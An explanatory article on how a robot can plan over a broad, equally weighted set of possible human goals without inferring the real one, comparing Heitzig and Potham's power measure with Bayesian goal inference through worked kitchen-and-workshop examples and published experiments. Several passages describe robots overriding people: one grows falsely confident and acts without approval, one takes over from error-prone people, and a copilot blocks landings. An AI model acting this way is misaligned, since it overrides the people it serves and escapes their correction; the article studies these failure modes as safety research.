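# Non-informative priors over human goals for robots that do not infer what people want

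## What does it mean to plan for many possible goals without guessing the real one?

A non-informative prior over human goals is a list of things a person might want, with a probability for each, meant to favour none of them. Most designs for a helpful machine have it work out what its user wants and then help with that. The prior matters for a different design, which the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and the independent researcher Ram Potham proposed in 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their machine considers a broad range of goals that people might hold and acts so that people could attain many of them. It never has to find out which goal is the real one, but somebody has to supply the range of goals.

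### States, goals and a model of the person

A robot (in this literature, any AI system that acts) plans using a world model. The model describes the possible states of the world, the actions open to the robot and to each person, and the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, write this probability as Pr(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and a is the joint action of the robot and the people. For simplicity, they assume that there are finitely many states and that the world cannot return to an earlier one. Their world model contains no payoffs for the robot or the people.

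A goal is the set of all states in which the person would consider it attained. The goal "there is fresh bread on the table" contains an enormous number of states, because everything else can vary, such as whether the lights are on or where the cat is. Goals can overlap, and a state either attains a goal fully or doesn't attain it at all. Some wishes concern a course of events instead of a state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the examples of eating an apple after finishing the coffee and never entering a certain room. Both can be treated as sets of states if each state includes a record of the events that led to it.

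The goal set is the list of goals that the robot takes into account for a person. Heitzig and Potham (2026) set one condition for it, coverage, which means that every state must belong to at least one goal in the set. Goal weights determine how much each goal counts in the robot's calculation. Their measure weights all goals equally, which is still a choice of weights.

The remaining piece is a model of the person, called a goal-conditioned human policy. For each state and each goal on the list, it gives the probability that the person would take each action if they held that goal. These probabilities can account for slips and habits. In one version that Heitzig and Potham sketch, the person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses imperfectly, so better actions are more likely but never certain. The policy describes what someone who wanted bread would do, without estimating whether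 this person wants bread.

The robot can use the world model and the human policy to compute a goal-attainment capability, C, which is the probability that the person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. C lies between 0 and 1.

### Two locked rooms and three robots

Suppose a person stands in a hallway between two locked rooms, and a robot can unlock only one of them. In the kitchen the person could make soup, bread, coffee or a packed lunch. In the workshop they could mend a chair, sharpen a saw or paint a shelf. These seven outcomes form the goal set, and the robot does not know which of them the person wants. (Strictly, coverage would demand an eighth goal for the hallway itself. It would add the same amount on both sides, so the example leaves it out.)

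If the person always succeeds at a goal when its room is open, and there is no penalty for delay, unlocking the kitchen gives four goals a capability of 1 and the other three a capability of 0. Unlocking the workshop does the reverse. These numbers also depend on the human policy. If the person burns nine loaves in ten, the capability for bread is only 0.1 even with the kitchen open, and the kitchen's advantage over the workshop almost disappears.

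An inferring robot estimates the person's goal. It might start with a probability of 1/7 for each goal, which puts 4/7, or 57 per cent, on the kitchen. Then the person takes a step towards the workshop. Suppose that, under the human policy, people who want a workshop outcome take that step nine times in ten, and people who want a kitchen outcome take it one time in ten. The robot updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's probability by the probability of the step given that goal, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The workshop's share rises from 3/7 to (3 × 0.9) / (3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or about 0.87, so the robot unlocks the workshop.

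Robot arms that share control with a user infer which of a set of likely goals the user holds. The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) maintains such a set for the current scene and uses the result of the inference to help steer the arm. This works only if the user's real goal is in the set, so the designer still has to draw up a list of goals.

A fixed-prior robot starts from the same seven probabilities and never revises them. Even if the person steps towards the workshop or tries its door, the kitchen goals still have a total probability of 4/7, so the robot unlocks the kitchen. But a designer who believes that people in this house mostly come home to mend things might give each workshop goal a probability of 2/10 and each kitchen goal 1/10. The workshop goals then total 6/10, so the robot unlocks the workshop every day, regardless of who is in the hallway.

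A counting robot compares actions by how many goals they make attainable for the person, without assigning probabilities to which goal the person has. If unlocking the kitchen makes four goals attainable and unlocking the workshop makes three, the robot prefers to unlock the kitchen. Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power is of this type and converts the person's capabilities into bits. Four goals the person can surely attain give 2 bits, and three give about 1.58.

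### What "non-informative" promises

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before seeing the evidence. Statisticians call a prior non-informative when they intend it to express no opinion about which possibility is true, so that the conclusions depend as little as possible on the analyst's assumptions. The obvious candidate is the uniform prior, which gives every possibility the same probability.

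An ordinary statistician can be a little careless about the prior, because evidence gradually outweighs it. If the inferring robot had begun with even odds on the two rooms instead of the seven outcomes, the workshop's probability would have started at 0.50 instead of 0.43. After one step towards the workshop, the two versions would give it 0.90 and 0.87, and after a second equally informative step they would differ by less than half a percentage point. A robot that never updates keeps any opinion built into its prior. It is easy to build one in by accident, because even odds on rooms and even odds on outcomes both look neutral but give the workshop different probabilities.

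### Is counting just a prior under another name?

With equal weights, the fixed-prior robot and the counting robot always unlock the same door, because the average of seven numbers is their sum divided by seven. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive the correspondence for Heitzig and Potham's measure by treating a goal's capability, raised to the formula's exponent, as the probability of an abstract event called success. They give all N goals the same prior probability. A person's power then equals log₂ N plus the base-2 logarithm of the overall probability of success. With the kitchen open, that is log₂ 7 + log₂ (4/7) = log₂ 4, or 2 bits, as before.

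They nonetheless deny that the robot holds this prior. They say a prior belongs to an observer who tries to infer the goal from what happens, whereas the robot's score "carries no prior" because the robot has a list of possible goals but no belief about which one is real.

Unlike a count of attainable goals, a prior over goals can be a bad forecast. If seven in ten people who stand in that hallway want the workshop, the uniform prior underestimates how many do. The kitchen still makes four goals attainable, so a critic of the count has to argue that the number of attainable goals is the wrong thing for a robot to care about. A prior should also be updated as evidence comes in. Someone who puts 4/7 on the kitchen, and still does after watching the person walk to the workshop, is discarding that evidence and should explain why.

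In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wanted a robot to remain open to human correction, so they assumed that a person's goals might change at any time and modelled them as independent uniform draws. If the next goal were a fresh draw, the robot could learn nothing about it from the person's last step towards the workshop. This assumption describes people poorly, since someone who is walking to the workshop generally still wants to go there ten seconds later. If the assumption is justified, it is because of the behaviour it produces in the robot.

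A counting robot still needs some probabilities over goals. It scores a state by counting, but to plan ahead it must forecast what people will do, which depends on what they want. The 2025 design makes this forecast by averaging over uniformly drawn goals. The 2026 paper also averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. If a flatmate also roams the hallway, the robot has to allow for the flatmate getting to the stove first, so it needs some assumption about how often the flatmate would want to. Heitzig and Potham's robot therefore predicts behaviour much like a fixed-prior robot, even though it scores states by counting.

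### Where the proposal comes from

Heitzig and Potham posted their first paper on 31 July 2025 and revised it on 4 August. It described a person's power as, in essence, the number of goals the person can freely choose to reach, given what they know, how well they reason and what others do. They justified their formulas with a list of desirable properties and added a learning algorithm with a small simulation. In August 2026 they published a reworked version as a new paper, which derives much of the same structure from explicit axioms and leaves scalable algorithms for later work. It also slightly changes the coverage requirement, so that every state has to belong to at least one goal, whereas the 2025 paper required every possible course of events to fulfil at least one.

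In both, the central commitment is that the robot "neither knows nor forms beliefs about" people's actual goals. The authors contrast this with assistance games, models in which the robot is uncertain about a person's true preferences and learns them by interacting with the person. They avoid this approach, arguing that human goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them.

Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis, which they have only begun to explore, is that a completely goal-agnostic approach is already enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. According to the abstract of a talk by Heitzig, in Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *GSAI Seminar October 2025* (2025), an agent that fully maximised the measure would be "guaranteed" (quotation marks in the original) not to disempower humanity. This claim holds only relative to the robot's world model and this definition of power.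 Since the definition sums over the goal set, the guarantee can be no better than that set.

Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot can be useful without inferring what people want, because it has a reason to let them choose. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person wants either task A or task B. If the robot simply performs A, only one goal is attainable. The robot can instead commit in advance to performing A if the person presses one button and B if they press the other, so a person rational enough to use the buttons can have either. This commitment scores higher, so the robot makes it, and the person gets the task they want without the robot estimating which one that is. In the hallway, a robot that could install a labelled button for each door and commit to opening whichever door the person chose would make seven goals attainable instead of four. A person who wanted to sleep in the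 attic would gain nothing from this, since no goal on the list involves the attic.

Heitzig and Potham describe a middle course between a robot that only empowers people and one that only assists them with what they seem to want. It replaces the plain sum over goals with an average under a prior that changes as the robot observes people. By setting how fast the robot learns and forgets, a designer could move gradually from the first type of robot to the second. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, and they list the choice of potential goals as one place where it might fail.

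In making that choice, the designer decides which goals are on the list and how much each one counts. Either decision alone can change which door the robot opens in the hallway. If the designer removes coffee and the packed lunch, the workshop wins by three goals to two. It also wins, by five to four, if all seven goals stay on the list but the mended chair counts three times.

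## How does a robot turn a set of possible goals into a decision?

A robot that gives equal weight to soup, bread, coffee and a packed lunch has no reason to make a person soup rather than coffee, but it does have a reason to unlock the kitchen so they can make their own choice. If the person is equally likely to want any of the four, a robot that chooses for them will be right one time in four, while a person who can cook and has an open kitchen will get what they want every time. Unlocking the door helps even though it teaches the robot nothing about the person's wishes, because the person already knows them and can now act on them.

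Economists have studied this reasoning in people who choose for their future selves. In 1979 David Kreps analysed what he called a preference for flexibility. Someone who picks a menu today and a dish from it later, and who is unsure what they will feel like eating, likes a larger menu at least as much as a smaller one. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended his analysis. In its model the chooser acts as if she had coherent beliefs about a set of possible future preferences, and an observer can work out from her choices among menus which preferences are in the set.

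Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses a menu of options for someone else without inferring what that person wants, so it needs another way to score menus. The 2026 paper assigns each goal a capability, then combines the capabilities into one number, the person's power.

### How attainable is a single goal?

Heitzig and Potham calculate the capability C backwards from the end. In a state that attains the goal, C is 1. In a final state that does not attain it, C is 0, because nothing more can happen. In every other state s,

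C(s) = γ × Σ Pr(s′) × C(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and Pr(s′) is the probability of s′ if the person pursues this goal. The factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, discounts for one step of delay.

If the goal is to have bread on the table and γ = 0.99, C is 1 once the bread is there. One step earlier, the person is in the kitchen with the last of the flour. They bake the loaf properly nine times in ten and burn it otherwise, so C = 0.99 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.891. One step before that, the person is in the hallway and the kitchen is open, so C is 0.99 × 0.891, or about 0.88. If the kitchen is still locked but the robot is certain to open it, C is about 0.87. The calculation stops at the first success, so losing the bread afterwards does not change C.

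The robot's own behaviour affects these probabilities. If it opened the kitchen only half the time and the workshop otherwise, C for bread in the locked hallway would fall to about 0.44. The robot also needs C to decide what to do, so the calculation works backwards to avoid circularity. By the time it reaches the hallway, it has already settled what the robot will do in every later state. The modelled person also reacts only to what the robot has done so far, not to its unobserved plans.

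Heitzig and Potham support this recursion with six axioms. For example, C must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it must rise when the prospects in the next state improve. The axioms do not fully determine the formula, because they leave open two increasing functions, one applied to the capabilities before averaging and one applied afterwards. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest pair, which makes C a (discounted) probability, and they call this choice pragmatic. A designer could also satisfy all six axioms by squaring the capabilities before averaging, taking the square root of the average, and then discounting. A goal that depends on a coin toss would then have a capability of about 0.71 before discounting, instead of 0.5.

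### How do many capabilities become one number?

The formula for individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal in the set and the reliability exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive it from seven axioms, most of which one can check against the hallway.

Neutrality means that a person's power depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to. If coffee and the mended chair swapped capabilities, the person's power would stay the same. This axiom is why the goals have equal weights. An independence axiom adds that a goal which is equally attainable in two states does not affect which state gives the person more power. Power must also rise smoothly with each capability. By a classical theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, these conditions imply that each goal makes a separate contribution and that power depends only on the total.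 Variety therefore adds nothing extra, so a fourth kind of soup adds as much power as the first did, and as much as a packed lunch would have added.

Under another axiom, adding a goal that the person cannot reach must not change power. If the designer adds "sleep in the attic" to the list and the attic is sealed, that goal must contribute exactly zero. This rules out average capability as the measure, because adding the attic goal would lower the average with the kitchen open from 4/7 to 4/8.

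Under the reliability axiom, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Suppose soup and bread each have a capability of 0.5. If soup rises to 0.6 and bread falls to 0.4, their total is unchanged, but power must increase. Each goal's contribution therefore has to grow faster than its capability. Squaring each capability does this, since 0.36 + 0.16 is more than 0.25 + 0.25.

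Many other functions also reward reliability, but delay invariance eliminates most of them. Under this axiom, a delay that shrinks all capabilities by the same factor must not reverse a comparison between two states. Suppose that each goal contributed C + C⁴. One sure goal would contribute 2 and two goals at 0.6 would contribute about 1.46 together, so the sure goal would score higher. If a long delay cut all the capabilities to a tenth, the totals would be about 0.10 and 0.12, and the pair would score higher. Positive powers of C never produce such reversals. Logarithms and negative powers don't either, but they are undefined for unreachable goals, which have C = 0. This leaves C^ζ, and the reliability axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1.

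The logarithm comes from the additivity axiom. Suppose the person also has a radio with two stations, unrelated to the kitchen. A combined goal might be soup with the news or bread with music, and there are 4 × 2 = 8 of these. The axiom requires the power over dishes and the power over stations to add up to the power over combinations. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the kitchen's 2 bits and the radio's 1 bit make the 3 bits that eight sure goals should give. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called the choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", and the additivity axiom of 2026 gives it a justification. The choice has little effect on what the robot does, because the next stage of the calculation raises 2 to a multiple of I, which undoes the logarithm.

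### What does the reliability exponent do?

The table below gives a person's power in bits for several situations, ignoring delay. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2. Their axioms exclude ζ = 1, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it in their simulations.

| Situation | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen open, four sure outcomes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Workshop open, three sure outcomes | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
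| Two sure outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four outcomes, each with probability one half | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Robot always makes soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot draws one of four dishes at random | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The exponent ζ matters only when people might fail. With ζ = 1, four outcomes that each have a 50 per cent chance are worth as much as two certain ones. With ζ = 2, each of the four contributes only a quarter, so they add up to 1, which is 0 bits. The exponent can also change which door the robot opens. If workshop projects always succeed and every dish has the same chance of success, the robot opens the kitchen door only when that chance is above 75 per cent at ζ = 1, 87 per cent at ζ = 2 or 93 per cent at ζ = 4.

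Two rows of the table are harder to accept. At ζ = 2, a person who can try to make any of the four dishes and succeeds half the time has 0 bits of power, the same as a person who gets soup whatever they do. Yet if all four wishes are equally likely, the first person gets the dish they want twice as often as the second. A robot that had only these two options would be indifferent between them, and if the first person's success rate fell to 45 per cent, it would make the soup. The robot would usually have a better option, such as cooking to order. When it doesn't, a high exponent gives it a reason to take over from people who make mistakes. This effect is weaker when there are more goals. With a hundred dishes, the first person would need to succeed only one time in ten to match the fixed soup.

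Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 mainly from symmetry. If k goals divide up the possible outcomes without overlap, a person with full control over the outcome has log₂ k bits of power. If pure chance decides, with equal probabilities and regardless of what the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ k. They interpret this as "nature" holding all the power, and suggest that it should lie as far below zero as full control lies above it, which requires ζ = 2. They add that ζ = 2 gives a simpler formula for the link with empowerment and a close relation to collision entropy, a known measure of randomness. These arguments rest on mathematical neatness rather than on evidence about how people trade a long list of unreliable options against a short list of reliable ones.

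The penalty for unreliable outcomes also depends on the pragmatic choice of how to define C. With the square-root version of the recursion, a coin-toss outcome would have a capability of about 0.71. Its square is 0.5, so four of these outcomes would again be worth two sure ones, even at ζ = 2. The seven axioms about power penalise low capabilities, but they cannot determine how low a risky outcome's capability should be.

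### How many options should a fallible person get?

An exponent above 1 also makes the robot stop adding options at some point. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu of k options, each of which attains a different goal. The person tends to take the option they want but sometimes errs. The parameter β (beta) describes how reliable they are. They are e^β times as likely to take the option they want as to take any particular other one, which at β = 2 is about 7.4 times. The chance that they take the right option is

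C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

This is the same for each of the k goals, so the sum in the power formula is k × C^ζ. Adding an option increases k and lowers C. To find the best balance, take the logarithm of the sum and set its derivative with respect to k to zero, which gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1). Solving for k gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number of options, k, is 6.39, so the robot would offer about six. The person's power is then about 1.09 bits, compared with 0.63 bits for two options and 0.65 for twenty. With 41 options it falls slightly below zero, so by this formula the person has less power than someone with no choice. A robot that maximises empowerment, a measure that ignores goals, would instead offer as many options as it could.

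The number six depends heavily on ζ. At ζ = 4, the best menu has about two options. As ζ approaches 1, the best menu size grows without limit, because at ζ = 1 each extra option still adds a little power.

Even with the best menu, people often choose the wrong option. With six options and β = 2, the person picks the one they want only about 60 per cent of the time. More careful people don't do better, because the robot gives them longer menus. At β = 4 and ζ = 2, it would offer about 54 options, and the person would pick the right one roughly half the time, compared with 92 per cent of the time with six options. The long menu scores higher because the formula counts how many goals are within reach, but a person whose goal is among the first six would do better with the short menu.

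Economists have another reason for shortening menus. Dekel and colleagues allow for a person who sometimes prefers to commit in advance, such as someone who expects to be tempted by dessert. The menu formula shortens the list only because people make mistakes when choosing, and doesn't account for temptation.

The robot can also guard against mistaken orders by asking for confirmation. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the robot obeys the first order, the capability for each task is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, with the same discount as before. If it asks once for confirmation, two correct answers in a row (81 per cent) lead to the right task and two wrong ones (1 per cent) to the wrong task. In the remaining 18 per cent of cases the answers conflict and the exchange starts again. The capability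 rises to about 0.964 despite the extra step. The robot asks only once before it obeys, because a second request would lower the capability to about 0.958, with the added delay and more frequent restarts outweighing the errors prevented.

### From a person's power to an action

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual powers so that those with the least power count most. At their formula's middling setting for inequality, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to one other person who also started with 1 bit. The robot then combines the results over time, discounting later moments and penalising uneven paths. It also combines them over possible futures, penalising uncertainty.

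This gives every state a long-term score, and the robot is more likely to choose actions that lead to higher-scoring states. The probability of each action is proportional to 2 raised to the power β_r times the action's score, so a higher β_r makes the robot choose the best action more often. Suppose there is only one person in the hallway, the robot looks no further ahead than the moment after it opens a door, and all the parameters for inequality and uncertainty are 1. The scores are then 2 bits for the kitchen and 1.58 bits for the workshop. The robot opens the kitchen 57 per cent of the time with β_r = 1, 81 per cent of the time with β_r = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's small gridworld test, and almost always with β_r = 20.

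Heitzig and Potham accept the occasional inferior action as a precaution, because a robot that always took the top-scoring action would exploit any error in its world model and any aspect of power that the measure leaves out. The robot therefore sometimes opens the workshop even when it scores the kitchen higher. The more a designer trusts the goal set, the higher they will want β_r to be.

### Are equal weights a belief or a value judgement?

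In the Bayesian reading of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, power is log₂ N plus the logarithm of the probability of success, and the meaning of success depends on ζ. At ζ = 1 and without a discount, success means that the person pursues a randomly drawn goal and attains it. At ζ = 2, the robot in effect scores how likely the person is to attain the goal in both of two independent attempts, which is C². With four dishes that each succeed half the time, this probability is 1/4, and log₂ 4 + log₂ (1/4) gives the 0 bits in the table.

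Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of each goal given that the person succeeded, which equals the goal's share of the sum in the power formula. If the person burns nine loaves in ten but cooks the other three dishes perfectly, bread's share is 0.01 / 3.01, or about 0.3 per cent. This small share means that the robot's score hardly depends on bread, not that the person is unlikely to want it. A robot that chose its actions by this score would have almost no reason to protect the person's remaining chance of a good loaf.

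The sealed attic supports Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' view that the score contains no prior. Adding the attic to the list raises N from seven to eight and lowers the probability of success from 4/7 to 4/8. These changes cancel, so power stays at 2 bits. If the score were a forecast of whether the person will get what they want, it would have fallen.

The mathematics alone does not determine whether a weight expresses a belief. A designer might count the mended chair three times because people want one three times as often, or because having one matters three times as much. The robot would behave identically either way. Economists face the same difficulty with menus. Someone who gives up two desserts to keep soup on the menu may think she will probably want soup, or she may think it unlikely but expect to want it very badly. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*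 that the existing models of such choices could not separate beliefs from tastes.

*Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) separates a person's beliefs from her tastes by letting her choice of menu depend on outside information. Suppose the weather forecast changes how likely she is to want soup but not how much she enjoys it when she does. If she insists on a menu with soup only when the forecast is cold, her choices reveal something about her beliefs. The paper proves that choices identify the beliefs, and in a suitable sense the tastes, exactly when they satisfy an additional axiom about how the ranking of menus varies with the information.

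The same test works on the robot. The weights in Heitzig and Potham's score do not change when the person walks to the workshop, so they behave like a judgement that each goal on the list is equally worth being able to attain. The neutrality axiom asserts this judgement. If the designer adopted Heitzig and Potham's middle course and let the weights change as the robot observed the person, the weights would become beliefs.

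Equal weights act as beliefs when the robot forecasts what other people will do. If the flatmate nearly always wants coffee, an equal average underestimates how often the stove will be busy, and the robot overrates the kitchen. A designer could correct this by using the flatmate's observed habits for the prediction, while still counting all of the first person's goals equally. However, observed habits could not settle a dispute about the scoring weights. Someone who thinks a mended chair should count for more than a painted shelf has to argue that it is more important for people to be able to mend their chairs.

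## Why not infer the actual goal, and what does that cost?

The counting robot unlocks the kitchen even when a person is walking towards the workshop with a broken chair. Most people who build helpful robots would call that a defect, because they want the robot to watch the person, infer their goal and open the workshop. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give up this ability, and their reasons are stronger in some situations than in others.

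### The case for inference

The standard model of a robot that infers goals is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a version in which a person and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment. Both try to maximise the same reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is. The rule depends on the person's goal, which only the person knows. Like the inferring robot in the hallway, this one updates its probabilities after each of the person's moves, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because they share a reward function, the robot has a reason to learn the goal and the person has a reason to show it.

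One argument for this design is that people are bad at writing down what they want. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Anca Dragan (2017) proposes that a robot should never take its stated objective for granted, and should treat the person's movements, corrections and orders as evidence about the real one, along with any reward function a designer has tried to specify.

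Inference also makes a robot quicker to help. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. One version of the robot stuck to its original plan. Another replanned each time the person reached a target, and teams finished significantly faster with it than with the first. A third version used Bayesian inference to predict the person's next target and replanned before the person got there, and it did better still.

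The safety argument concerns orders to stop. Dragan reports a proof that a robot has a positive incentive to accept such orders if it treats them as information about its objective. Suppose a robot is about to paint a shelf and is 60 per cent sure that the person wants this. The result is worth 1 if they do and −1 if they don't, so painting straight away is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot first lets the person stop it, and the person does so exactly when they don't want the shelf painted, the average rises by 0.4 to 0.6, because the robot avoids the 40 per cent chance of a result worth −1.

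The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it learns. If waiting reduces utility by 0.01, the robot stops waiting once it is more than 99 per cent sure. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, so it matters a lot whether a robot can become that sure of something false.

### When several goals explain the same behaviour

A robot can learn a goal from behaviour only if people with different goals behave differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure how much an observer could learn this way and call it goal revelation. With seven equally likely goals, the observer starts with log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits of uncertainty. If people always walk straight to the room they need, the observer learns 0.99 bits from the route and 1.82 bits of uncertainty remain, because someone who wants soup and someone who wants bread take the same route.

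The problem is worse for reward functions, which can differ in many more ways than a list of goals. Suppose one reward function gives a point for bread, while another also gives a point for entering the kitchen and takes one away for leaving it. If the person always ends the day in the hallway, the extra points cancel and both functions rank all plans identically, so no amount of watching could tell them apart. Heitzig and Potham cite a 2021 paper by Haoyang Cao and colleagues on this ambiguity when they say that human goals are non-identifiable.

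Defenders of inference can reply that a robot needs to distinguish only those goals that call for different help. Someone walking to the workshop may want to mend a chair or sharpen a saw, but opening the workshop door helps with either. The two reward functions also recommend the same help, as long as the situation stays the same. Their recommendations differ if the robot gains the power to keep the person in the kitchen overnight, because the person would then be a point better off under the second function. The ambiguity therefore matters most when a robot can bring about situations in which nobody has seen the person choose.

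Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to tell what people want from how well they pursue it. Someone who burns nine loaves in ten may be a poor baker who wants bread or a skilled one who wants charcoal. A robot that infers goals therefore has to assume something about how people choose, usually that they are roughly rational. Heitzig and Potham's robot also makes such an assumption, because it needs a goal-conditioned human policy. Learning that policy from observation would require knowing what the observed people wanted. The robot avoids guessing a particular person's goal, but it still relies on a model with the same weakness.

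### When the real goal is not on the list

Suppose the kitchen is open and the person is looking for the cat, a goal the robot's designer never thought of. The robot considers soup, bread, coffee and a packed lunch, and gives each a probability of 1/4. The cat likes to sit by the coffee machine. Each thing the person does, such as glancing at the counter or stepping towards it, is therefore three times as likely if they want coffee as if they want any of the other three. After n such observations, the probability of coffee is

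3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 3)

This probability is 50 per cent after one observation, 90 per cent after three, 98.8 per cent after five and 99.995 per cent after ten. After the sixth observation, a robot with the same penalty for waiting as in the shelf example would stop asking for approval and make coffee.

Bayes' rule produces this confidence because it only compares the candidates with one another. Coffee can explain the person's actions poorly and still be rated the most likely goal, as long as the other candidates explain them worse. A possible remedy is to check whether any candidate fits well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw moves that were very unlikely under every goal.

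A designer could also add a candidate called "something else", which helps when the person's moves are unlikely under every dish, but not when a person looking for the cat moves like one who wants coffee. Suppose the person has ten possible moves at each step, and "something else" gives each a probability of 10 per cent. If each observed move has a probability of 3 per cent under coffee and 1 per cent under the other dishes, "something else" soon becomes more probable than coffee. But if each has a probability of 30 per cent under coffee and 10 per cent under the other dishes, "something else" fits the moves no better than soup does, and the robot still infers coffee.

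The cat is missing from the counting robot's list too, so that robot has no reason to help find it. However, it does not become more confident in a wrong answer as the person keeps searching, and if it opens the kitchen to give access to soup and coffee, the person can also look for the cat there.

A change of mind causes similar trouble even when the list of goals is complete. If each observation favours the person's current goal by three to one, and the person wants coffee for ten observations before switching to soup, the robot needs ten more observations to consider the two equally likely and an eleventh to favour soup. The robot can allow for this by assuming that goals sometimes change.

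### When no move can correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot that infers the goal can also be stuck with a wrong belief from the start. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape could take it at the side or on top.

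The robot assumes that the person acts as if they were building alone. It therefore expects a side block every time if they want the first shape and half the time if they want the second. If the robot initially gives the person's real goal a probability of b, a side block raises this to

2b / (1 + b)

The robot's belief in the right shape rises only from 0.3 to 0.46, so it finishes the wrong shape. A block on top would be worse, because it fits only the wrong shape. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop it from building that shape.

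A uniform prior avoids the problem here, because a side block raises the right shape's probability from 0.5 to 0.67, but it might not with a longer list of shapes. Suppose there are four shapes, and the three wrong ones all allow either move. The right shape then starts at 0.25, and a side block raises it only to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the wrong ones. If the three wrong shapes all need a top block next, the robot places one, even though it started with equal probabilities for all four shapes.

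Lazarski and Fernández Fisac improve the robot's inference by having it assume that the person knows it is inferring their goal from their moves. Someone who wanted the second shape would then put a block on top, because that is the clearer signal, so a block at the side must come from someone who wants the first shape. In the class of games they study, where each goal can be matched with its own distinguishing action, one round of this reasoning identifies the goal whatever the robot's prior.

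Other researchers have worried that the method depends on people choosing their moves as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that, even if this assumption is inaccurate, the robot responds more strongly to what the person does, which gives the person more control. At least in games of this kind, that is a good reply to the objection that robots that infer goals stop deferring to people. But it doesn't help someone whose shape is not among the robot's candidates.

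### What happened when researchers compared the two

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared goal inference with a robot that had no list of goals. This robot maximised the person's empowerment, which depends on how many distinguishable future states the person can reach. In the main comparison, a simulated person on a grid moved greedily towards a goal square, but heavy blocks that only the robot could move stood in the way. The robot could see the person and the blocks but not the goal.

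Du and colleagues varied how many candidate goals the inferring robot considered and whether the true goal was among them. They ran 100 trials with random goals in each of two layouts. In one, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks trapped the person in the centre. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table shows the success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

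| Robot | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Inference worked better than empowerment when the list of possible goals was short and included the true one. It succeeded every time, and in the centre layout the person needed about half as many steps as with the empowerment robot. When the true goal was missing or the list was very long, inference failed in up to half the trials, while empowerment never failed. The failures with long lists are more surprising, because listing every square seems the safest way to avoid leaving out the true goal.

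The failures occurred when the robot, mistaken or unsure about the goal, pushed a block onto it. The person then stood waiting beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, so it did nothing to fix the problem. A real person would probably point or complain, so the experiment exaggerates how long such a mistake would last. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that moment would have unblocked the goal, and they suggest combining the two methods.

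The researchers also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary learning copilot and 33 per cent of the time with one that also received a small reward for a rough substitute for empowerment. The second copilot mostly steadied the craft. When the extra reward was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. The study shows that empowerment can help real people, but not that it beats a good inference method, because the ordinary copilot had no explicit list of goals.

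These results also do not transfer directly to Heitzig and Potham's robot, which counts attainable goals instead of reachable states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment, goal revelation and individual power agreed on the best state only about half the time in random simulated environments.

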